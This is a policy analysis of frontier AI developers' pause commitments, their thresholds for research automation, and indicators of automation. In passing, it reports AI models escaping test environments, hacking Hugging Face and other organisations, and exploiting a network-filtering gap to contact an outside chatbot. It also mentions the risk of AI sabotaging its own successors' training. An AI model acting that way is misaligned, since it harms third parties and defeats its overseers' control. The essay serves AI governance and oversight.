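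The policy's earlier history fits this. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It widened the exception in the second version to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and it removed the promise in the third.

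### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writes that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that doing so makes future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. He still prefers announcing a change in advance to making it quietly just before a release. He adds that Anthropic had already altered some of its requirements when they became inconvenient.

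Much of the dispute is about what Anthropic had promised. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses to the mast. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. After the policy changed, he maintained that he had only said what the conditions were, not that they would never change. The policy had always allowed for revision, but if a company can rewrite a promise whenever it likes, its employees shouldn't tell outsiders that the promise is binding.

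Habryka also thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he thinks the company should never have published it and should face consequences for going back on it. In the test's terms, he wants outsiders to impose *P* even when they agree with the decision. That makes sense if one cares about the next promise, since a developer that faces no consequences for withdrawing this one will expect none next time.

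Ruben Bloom, another critic, saw a pattern of assurances that didn't last. Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and he took this as a reason to worry less. When that assurance lapsed, the scaling policy took its place, and now Anthropic has dropped its pause commitment too. Sam Bowman of Anthropic instead said that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026.

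If Bowman is right, Anthropic had learned something new, so this was not pure time inconsistency, in which a promise fails even though events turn out as expected. But Bloom says he predicted years ago that competition would weaken such commitments, so at least some people foresaw the outcome. The distinction is of limited use to someone deciding how far to trust a pause commitment, because competition was always likely. A promise that holds only in a favourable political climate should state that condition.

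Williams and Freund, writing in their own name for the Centre for the Governance of AI, were critical at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use its exception when the time came, which would tempt it to play down the risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about the risks. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

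Their argument would be decisive if the promise had no effect on Anthropic's behaviour, but they also say that it raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, so it added to *P*. In the invented example, the developer that can plainly see the danger pauses because 40 favours continuing and 41 weighs against it. Without the penalty of 5, only 36 would weigh against continuing, and the developer would carry on. A promise that a company would break in most circumstances may still change its decision in the most dangerous ones, and Anthropic gave up that possibility in exchange for candour.

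Williams and Freund point out that many other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and could use the withdrawal as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, any developer that breaks or withdraws a promise will attract less criticism, because its competitors will have already done the same.

### OpenAI stops some of its work

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 looks more encouraging. In July, its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet.

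The stoppage affected training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for success, and many of those tasks involve running code. OpenAI did not say how long the stoppage lasted. It restored a more restricted way of running code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

On 7 August OpenAI announced a further restriction in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra, a model it had not yet released, had performed well enough in tests that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks. The company stopped all internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. Some training and testing met the controls and went ahead, but a significant number of jobs were still on hold eleven days later.

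On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold afterwards, while smaller runs continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that other research and work on customer products also continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety concerns.

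Another escape led to the September pause. On 20 September, an internal research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filtering and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says the pause covered training, evaluations and any use of tools by the company's most capable models. OpenAI decided to start a new training run rather than resume training that model.

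According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), this pause ended on 1 October, after eleven days. The public learned of the restart more than three weeks later, when Reuters reported it on 24 October in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

All this happened after research automation had begun. On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. So a developer can interrupt its work even when AI is already doing part of the research, which is evidence against the strongest version of the argument for early triggers, according to which a company will never stop once automation is under way.

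It is weak evidence, though, because the interruptions would have lost OpenAI less ground to rivals than the pauses that a late trigger might require. If OpenAI had stopped all development and its rival had a multiplier of 1.7, the AI Futures Project's figure for Anthropic in the autumn, the two weeks in August would have opened a gap of about 24 days of progress at the old pace, and the eleven days in September about 19. The real gaps were probably smaller, because other work continued. A three-month pause at the same multiplier would open a gap of more than five months.

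OpenAI also had unusually good reasons to stop. Its models had just attacked other companies, and some of the work it did during the interruptions was security work it needed anyway. By late September it faced a Senate investigation and criticism over an agent's breach of an Australian government website. Carrying on as normal would have hurt OpenAI even if it had never promised anything. These conditions were much like those of the late trigger with visible danger, except that OpenAI had far less to lose by pausing.

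Visible danger does not always lead to a pause. TechSpot also reports that Anthropic admitted its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. Yet Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic may have been right about its own systems, but a company that doesn't want to pause can usually find some difference between itself and the company that did.

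### Whether a written trigger played a part

The July stoppage was an immediate response to the hack, and OpenAI's account of it mentions no condition written in advance. By contrast, when OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, it cited a threshold in its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI had promised there to halt further development of a model with critical cyber capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios also reported, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that the framework required the slowdown.

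This is the best example so far of a frontier developer acting on a written trigger. OpenAI also acted before it was certain. Forlini reports that the company had determined that Astra presented a critical risk, but OpenAI's own statements said only that it might. A developer that wanted to avoid acting could have ordered more tests and waited for a definite result. Anthropic had worried that its old policy would discourage it from declaring that a threshold had been crossed, but OpenAI at least came close to making such a declaration.

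However, OpenAI stopped only the work that failed its new controls. This may well have satisfied the framework, which required OpenAI only to specify adequate safeguards before continuing, but most people would understand halting development to mean much more.

The cause of the two-week pause in reinforcement learning is less clear. OpenAI said it decided to slow down because of both the Hugging Face hack and the evidence about Astra, and that rapid progress in its internal research had made the matter more urgent. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the hack. The written trigger may have contributed, but the hack alone might have been enough to cause the pause.

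I can find no sign of a written trigger behind the September pause. OpenAI stopped because a model had escaped, and it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that only OpenAI could judge. In the same month it held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which also seems to have been a judgement made at the time. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

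These decisions fit what Mowshowitz wrote in April, that he had more hope of a company taking a stand now than of one promising to take a stand later. If he is right, pause commitments matter less than their supporters think, and much depends on who is in charge when something goes wrong. But a written trigger gives a company a definite point at which to make such a decision, whereas a company that relies on its judgement in the moment has no particular occasion to make one unless there is an escape or a hack.

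The September escape also shows that a developer can fail to stop even when it wants to. In August OpenAI had said that staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. On 20 September the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Competition didn't cause this failure. The honouring test covers only a developer's willingness to stop, but a trigger also needs a shutdown system that works.

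None of these interruptions involved a trigger tied to research automation. The threshold that OpenAI cited in August concerned cyberattacks. Its framework has a separate threshold for AI that improves itself, but when the company reached its goal of an automated research intern, it treated this as a step towards a fully automated researcher by March 2028. It is still untested whether a developer would stop because its research was going too well, when no accident had happened.

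Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework by mid-August. The revision may make the framework stricter, since OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But OpenAI began the revision at about the time the framework's trigger first had consequences, and Anthropic's example gives outsiders reason to read the new version closely.

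### Conditions reached without a pause

Some people count many more failures than these. One argument from 2025 is based on the if-then commitments a sensible person would have written in 2020. These would probably have included a commitment to pause if an AI system seemed deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. According to the argument, AI systems had met or nearly met several such conditions by 2025, and developers should have paused until safety researchers agreed on what to do.

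No developer had signed those conditions, so the record cannot show that developers break their promises. It is also easy to pick conditions in hindsight that make the record look bad, and at least one of these was, by the argument's own account, only nearly met. But the record does weaken the idea that people find a danger more persuasive as it gets closer. Behaviour that would have alarmed people in 2020 was familiar by the time it arrived, and familiarity can make a pause seem less beneficial even as the danger grows.

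That leaves two cases in which a developer had made a promise. Anthropic withdrew its promise, while OpenAI acted on its promise, at least in part. The hack could explain the difference, because it made the danger visible at OpenAI. The scale of the pause could also explain it, since Anthropic was giving up an open-ended promise to pause, whereas OpenAI restricted some of its work for a matter of weeks. So could the companies' different leaders and finances. Two cases are too few to tell how much each of these factors mattered.

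Even for OpenAI alone, one honoured trigger should change our expectations only moderately. Suppose we thought OpenAI was equally likely to honour such triggers nine times in ten or five times in ten. Seeing it honour one would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 64%. The actual update should be smaller, because the halt was partial and OpenAI had other reasons to stop. We should update even less about whether it would honour a pause of several months at a multiplier of 4, because it would have to give up many times more than any loss it accepted in 2026.

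## Finding where current safety frameworks place their triggers

When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, it cited a threshold for cyberattacks that it had published the year before. Frontier developers have also published thresholds for research automation, but it is often hard to tell what they have promised to do when they reach one, because the threshold may be in a table, the promise to delay in an appendix, and the exception in a definition several pages away.

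Five questions bring out most of what matters.

1. Where is the research-automation threshold? Developers file it under headings such as "AI R&D", "machine learning R&D" or "self-improvement". If the threshold defines a special term, search the rest of the document for that term.
2. What does it measure? It may be what a model can do, how productive researchers are, or how fast AI is improving. Convert it to a progress multiplier if you can.
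3. What must the developer do once it crosses the threshold? "We will delay development" is a pause commitment, while "we recommend" and "we aim to" are not. A promise to delay a release leaves the research running.
4. Who decides that the developer has crossed it, and can anyone overrule them?
5. What lets the developer out? Look for conditions about competitors, and for the rules on amending the document.

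Here, a threshold is early if it corresponds to a multiplier below about 1.5 and late if it corresponds to 3 or more. Thresholds between those values are "at the rise", when automation is visibly changing the pace. These cutoffs are only conventions, and many thresholds are too vague to place exactly.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. A company can meet the policy's research-automation threshold in either of two ways. Under full substitution, Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Under "dramatic acceleration", Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. A substantial part of the doubling must plausibly come from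 automation rather than extra staff or computing power, and the trend must look likely to bring still faster progress.

Progress has to be twice as fast as each of two baselines. One is the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. The other is the fastest pace it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much.

In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. By Cotra's reasoning, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes about nine times the research labour, so AI will be contributing a very large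 amount of research by the time this threshold is met.

Dramatic acceleration corresponds to a multiplier of about 2, which is at the rise. A three-month pause starting then would create a capability gap of at least six months. Full substitution would almost certainly come later, at a much higher multiplier. Since either condition is enough to meet the trigger, dramatic acceleration should determine the trigger's date.

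Anthropic also writes in the policy that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with milder precautions may be sensible. The February version included the same remark, but by July Anthropic had not added such a threshold for the pace of research.

A company would probably meet one of the policy's thresholds sooner. This threshold covers AI systems that the company relies on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage its work, for instance by manipulating how it trains their successors. This risk can arise well before research speeds up much. But once it meets this threshold, Anthropic plans only to describe the risk and its precautions in its regular risk reports.

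### What Anthropic has promised to do

Anthropic lists its own plans for the research-automation threshold separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, and none of its own plans requires it to slow down. It plans to do ambitious research on security, and to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for signs of trouble. It also plans to test its models' behaviour systematically and improve its internal attacks on its own safeguards.

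The recommendations are far more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that even a thief backed by a leading state could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that no insider could either, including the chief executive. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause one on their own. A promise by Anthropic to stop until it could make these arguments would be a pause commitment with a safety case as the condition for resuming. But Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", for the competitive reasons it gave when it dropped its earlier promise.

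Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A of its policy. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models past the research-automation threshold, and they depend on where its competitors stand.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
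| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions match theirs |
| A competitor is close and has not shown that its models are safe | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other two and describes the situation Anthropic is most likely to face. OpenAI is openly working toward recursive self-improvement, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would also need strong evidence about the safety of every close competitor, and companies rarely give each other that much information.

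When Anthropic leads, its promise to delay holds only while the lead is significant, and delaying shrinks the lead. If it is eight months ahead and considers three months the smallest significant lead, it has to delay for at most five months. If the missing safeguards take nine months, it can resume without them. With a four-month lead, it might never have to delay, because a competitor four months behind will arguably have such a model "soon". Anthropic gives no number for "soon" or "significant".

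Anthropic never has to give up first place to keep a promise this limited, so a board is more likely to honour it than the open-ended promise it replaced. But for the same reason, it will rarely lead to a long pause.

Another difficulty is that "highly capable" is defined for a single model, whereas dramatic acceleration describes the pace of progress across many models. A company could be improving its models twice as fast as before without being able to identify one that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's promises to delay would then not apply.

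### Who decides

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help govern the company. The board and the trust must approve the decision only when Anthropic's case for continuing depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose the danger anyway.

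Anthropic must obtain at least one full external review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers would need to judge it. The trust can also ask for a review at other times, and it approves the reviewers. The reviewers may publish their disagreement, but Anthropic can go ahead regardless. The review requirement uses the term "highly capable", so it has the same difficulty with single models.

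Anthropic's board can amend the policy after consulting the trust. The company has to publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it could lawfully announce a weaker trigger and start relying on it the same day. Anyone who wants a trigger to last should ask for a notice period before changes take effect.

### How the threshold moved

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, but none for research automation. Reaching that threshold would have automatically required stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned it into a checkpoint that called for more testing and faster preparation, and added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.

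The same revision removed a numerical margin of safety. Anthropic had meant to keep a sixfold buffer between its current models and a dangerous threshold, but it found that its tests could not reliably measure the buffer, and in one area were not designed to. Karnofsky's suggestion of acting some distance before the danger had therefore already proved difficult for the first company to try it.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but admitted that the level was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of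 sabotage. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with one that dropped the lower level.

A rewrite on that scale takes longer than two weeks, so the February announcement can't have caused it. But the rewrite removed Anthropic's earliest research threshold just as the company's models approached it. Some of the lower level's requirements remain in the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold.

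Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026), a model met the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic chose the first meaning and said this did not significantly change the policy.

The two readings set very different thresholds. If research labour and computing power matter equally for finding better algorithms, doubling researchers' productivity makes algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of ordinary progress, overall progress is then only about 1.2 times as fast. One reading of the February text would therefore have set the threshold early, at doubled productivity, but Anthropic adopted the other, which sets it at the rise in the pace of progress.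 By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting that AI sped up their work about 12 times. These reports are probably generous, but a threshold of doubled productivity would very likely have been met some time before then.

Still, the clarification probably reflected what Anthropic had meant. The February text referred to AI progress and never mentioned productivity, and Anthropic had described the upper level in similar terms in 2025. A productivity threshold would also be hard to measure, because people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

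### AI that only offsets a slowdown

In July Anthropic settled whether the threshold compares progress with its earlier pace or with the pace it would have without AI. These can differ if good ideas are becoming harder to find. If progress without AI would fall to half its earlier pace, and AI doubled that slower pace, the company would be moving no faster than before.

Anthropic decided that progress would not meet the threshold if a slowdown from other causes cancelled out the gains from AI. It argued that if this kept happening, progress would probably continue at a steady pace. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and a steady pace is poor evidence of that. So progress must now be twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic has sustained, as well as twice as fast as it would expect without AI.

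The decision also makes sense if the threshold is meant to track how much ground a developer would lose to rivals by pausing, since a rival whose overall pace is unchanged gains no more during a pause than it would have before automation.

But a company excluded this way already depends on AI for half its progress, so a promise to stop only the automated part of its research would halve its pace. The slowdown could also end suddenly. If a shortage of chips were holding back progress and a large data centre then opened, the pace might double within a few months without any earlier trigger having fired. An early trigger should therefore be based on both how much of the research AI is doing and how fast the company is progressing.

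### Anthropic meets its threshold

Anthropic has since declared that it has met the threshold, so this is the first real test of what its policy requires. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the company's filings for its stock listing. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened to it before. On 10 November it disclosed that it had met the threshold, basing this judgement on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on the performance of its current ones.

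The word "expect" in the policy made this declaration possible. A day earlier, Anthropic had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold and did not seem close to replacing its researchers. On both growth curves fitted earlier to METR's estimate, the multiplier reaches 2 between about the end of December and early February, so counting expected progress may have brought the declaration forward by only two or three months. That is still better than waiting for benchmark scores to confirm the change.

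A threshold that depends on expectations is also harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. Well-informed people have also reached different conclusions about whether the threshold has already been crossed. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted evidence, concluded in early November that it had. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed as of mid-July. Both views could be right, because progress continued between July and November, but they show how much the wording leaves to judgement.

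Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. As Appendix A is written, meeting it has little effect on the pace of Anthropic's work, because the company would have to delay only if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close, or strong evidence that every close competitor was safe. Anthropic announced neither kind of evidence.

Anthropic did slow some of its work, though. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), it also delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six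 weeks, from November to January.

Amodei presented these measures as first steps towards legislation he would like to see, not as duties under the existing policy. So Anthropic acted more cautiously after crossing its threshold than its written commitments seem to have required. The policy allows this, and in it Anthropic had said it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that Appendix A does not cover. OpenAI's decision to stop in September did not depend on a written trigger either.

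One of the new measures does work like a trigger. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research to improve future models. The condition is unusually easy to check because it depends on when a training run ends, not on an estimate of how fast research is going. But Anthropic can continue the same research with older models, and it calls the measure an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the wait as hopelessly short. Parekh notes that Amodei himself proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

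This account may soon be out of date. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic announced plans for a separate framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. Anyone judging that framework could start by checking whether it includes a promise to delay that still applies when a careless competitor is close behind.

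### OpenAI's self-improvement levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "high" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Taken literally, that at most doubles the research labour, which again corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.2. This is an early threshold, and the automated research intern that OpenAI announced in September 2026 sounds close to it. At this level OpenAI has promised stronger security, but research can continue.

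As with cyberattacks, OpenAI promised to halt development only at the "critical" level, until it has specified safeguards. A model reaches that level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. The second condition corresponds to a multiplier of 5, so if "several months" means three, OpenAI would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace while confirming that it had met the condition.

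If OpenAI's multiplier follows either of the curves fitted to Anthropic's, it will reach 5 between about July 2027 and June 2028, and the trigger will be met some months later. The superhuman researcher could arrive first, but research would already be moving very fast by then. OpenAI's promise to halt is clearer than anything in Anthropic's current policy, but if the argument for early triggers is right, it takes effect when OpenAI will be least willing to keep it.

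OpenAI's leadership decides whether a model has reached a level, with advice from an internal staff group and oversight from a board committee. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's because it requires a competitor to have released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic's promise can lapse merely because a competitor is catching up.

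OpenAI was rewriting this framework by mid-August 2026, so a newer text may replace these levels. The most useful change would be to require a limited pause at the "high" level.

### Google DeepMind's machine-learning research levels

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, set two levels for machine-learning research and gave, as an example of reaching the lower one, a model that could make algorithms improve three times as fast. If algorithms supply half of ordinary progress, that would multiply overall progress by 2, the same as Anthropic's current threshold.

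The third version of Google's framework, from September 2025, no longer gives a number. A model reaches the lower level if people have used it to accelerate AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate as a result. "Substantially" could mean almost any speedup from 1.3 times upwards. The wording also requires the acceleration to have happened already, so a model can't reach this level before progress speeds up. The upper level comes late, because it requires a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team working on AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost as the people.

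At these levels, Google called for stronger protection against theft of the model and a review of the safety case before release or large-scale internal use. Reviewing internal use matters because a model speeds up research inside the company long before any customer sees it. But Google made no explicit promise to halt development at either level, and its own governance bodies decide whether a safety case is good enough. Google revised the framework twice in 2025, so a later version may have replaced this wording.

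### The frameworks compared

The December 2025 review of twelve developers' frameworks suggests that these three companies are fairly typical. Its scores for a commitment to halt development (50% for the best four, 25% or less for the other eight) average at most about 33%. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause two months after the review came out, so the review's scores for Anthropic describe a policy that no longer exists. The scores also measure companies' written policies rather than their actions. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra and Anthropic's delays in November both came after the review.

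It is roughly true that most triggers fire after pausing has become harder, but developers also have early thresholds for research automation. They attach reporting or security requirements to these and reserve any promise to stop for later thresholds or for favourable competitive conditions. Developers could therefore often make an early pause commitment by attaching a promise to pause to a threshold they have already published. The multipliers in the table are rough conversions, and the OpenAI and Google rows use the 2025 texts of their frameworks.

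| Trigger | Approximate multiplier | What follows | What lets the developer out | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: plausible sabotage by heavily used AI | Not tied to pace | Risk reports | Amendment by the board | Early |
| Anthropic: dramatic acceleration | 2 | Security and monitoring plans; delay only under Appendix A | A competitor close behind | At the rise |
| Anthropic: full substitution for research staff | Well above 2 | The same | The same | Late |
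| Anthropic: 14-day wait after training a frontier model | About 1.7 when adopted | No use of that model to improve later ones | Anthropic can end the experiment | At the rise |
| OpenAI: "high" self-improvement | 1.2 | Stronger security | A competitor's unsafe release | Early |
| OpenAI: "critical" self-improvement | 5 | Halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards | A competitor's unsafe release | Late |
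| Google DeepMind: substantial acceleration | Unspecified | Stronger security and a safety-case review | No promise to halt | At the rise |
| Google DeepMind: full automation of a research team | Probably above 3 | Stricter security and a safety-case review | No promise to halt | Late |

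## Choosing an early indicator of research automation

A good indicator for an early trigger would change before AI progress speeds up, because once the pace has visibly changed, pausing already means giving up more. Outsiders could measure it, whereas they could not check the forecasts Anthropic relied on when it declared in November that it had met its threshold. The indicator would stay reliable even after a company had a reason to keep it low. It would reflect progress as well as activity, since a company can keep thousands of AI agents busy without improving its models any faster.

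No known indicator does all of this. Changes in how researchers work appear first but relate only loosely to progress. The pace of progress directly affects how much there is to lose by pausing, but measuring it requires several new models. Most of the available numbers also come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports about themselves.

### Agent labour and code

OpenAI measures agent labour by adding up how long its coding agents run and converting the total into eight-hour workdays. In mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That is just under 25 hours of agent time per human workday, or about one agent per person running around the clock. Before June the ratio was below 1.

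The ratio rose early enough to be useful. If OpenAI's research sped up at about the same time as Anthropic's, a trigger set at one agent-workday per human workday would have fired when the multiplier was perhaps 1.2 or 1.3. But the ratio counts an agent that spends all night on a dead end the same as one that does useful work. A faster model finishes the same task in less time, so an improvement can lower the ratio. A company could also move work to tools that the ratio doesn't cover, and OpenAI's figures already leave out some usage.

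Spending on agents is harder to hide from an auditor. At the prices customers pay, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in August, and researchers in the top tenth each used more than $7,000 a day. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. These amounts would fall if AI became cheaper, even while agents did more of the research.

The share of code written by AI is the best-known indicator but one of the least useful. Infobae reported in October that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, citing the company's stock-listing documents. Earlier in the year the share was 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A share that high has little room to rise, so even large increases in AI output barely change it. If people keep writing the same amount by hand,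 a rise from 80% to 90% means total output has doubled, and a rise from 90% to 98% means it has grown fivefold.

The amount of code doesn't have this ceiling. Infobae also reported that Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. But according to tokenfeed, Anthropic had conceded that an earlier eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity, so the 45-fold increase doesn't show that Anthropic is improving its models 45 times as fast.

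### Why activity can soar while progress does not

Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors, explains much of the difference. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose AI makes 90% of the work on a project ten times faster. If the project used to take 100 hours, it now takes 10 hours for the part AI doesn't help with and 9 for the rest. That is 19 hours in total, or about 5.3 times faster. Even if the 90% took no time, the project would be only ten times faster.

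More than half of the remaining time now goes to the tenth of the work that AI does not help with. OpenAI expects this effect in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of people's effort and becoming the main bottlenecks. It also says a shortage of compute may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

Compute is also why speeding up labour speeds up progress by less. By the conversion used earlier, a 5.3-fold speedup of labour raises the multiplier only to about 1.6.

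| Share of work that AI makes ten times faster | Speedup of research labour | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 10 | 2.1 |

The 90% row is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.7 for Anthropic, but the assumptions are too rough for the match to mean much.

Writing code is only part of research. If it took 30% of researchers' time and AI made it ten times faster, labour would speed up 1.4 times, but overall progress would speed up by less than 10%. Amdahl's law, which gives the 1.4 figure, can understate the gain because it assumes that people keep doing the same projects. With cheap AI labour, a company can try ideas that nobody would have had time for.

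### Research led by AI

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research in August, up from under 1% in February. This measure should track research automation more closely, because leading a piece of work includes making many of the decisions about how to do it.

Between March and August the share doubled about once a month. At that rate it would go from 10% to 20% in only a month, so the exact level chosen matters little. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year.

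The ratings are the measure's weakness because Anthropic's own models produce them, and a new version may rate the same work differently. "Led" is also vague enough that a company could game the measure by keeping a person nominally in charge of every project. An outside evaluator could reduce both problems by having people rate a random sample of projects with the same instructions each quarter. The evaluator would still have to decide how to weight projects, because 26% of the work could be much more or much less than 26% of the value.

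### Long tasks and human help

Evaluators often measure what AI can do by how long the tasks it completes reliably would take a person. The Next Web reports that this length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Outsiders can run these tests, at least on released models. The measure also rises early, because a model has to be able to do long tasks before a company can hand them over.

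But AI models are nearing the limits of what existing tests can measure. Anthropic reported in its June essay that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. A trigger may never fire if its threshold is above the highest level its test can measure.

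Real work has no such ceiling, and OpenAI tracks how well its agents do on tasks its own researchers give them. It found that success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to intervene at least once. An AI system classified the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the uncertain ones, so the figures are least informative about work that is hard to judge. Anthropic has a similar measure. According to gentic.news, Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest open-ended tasks in May, up 50 percentage points.

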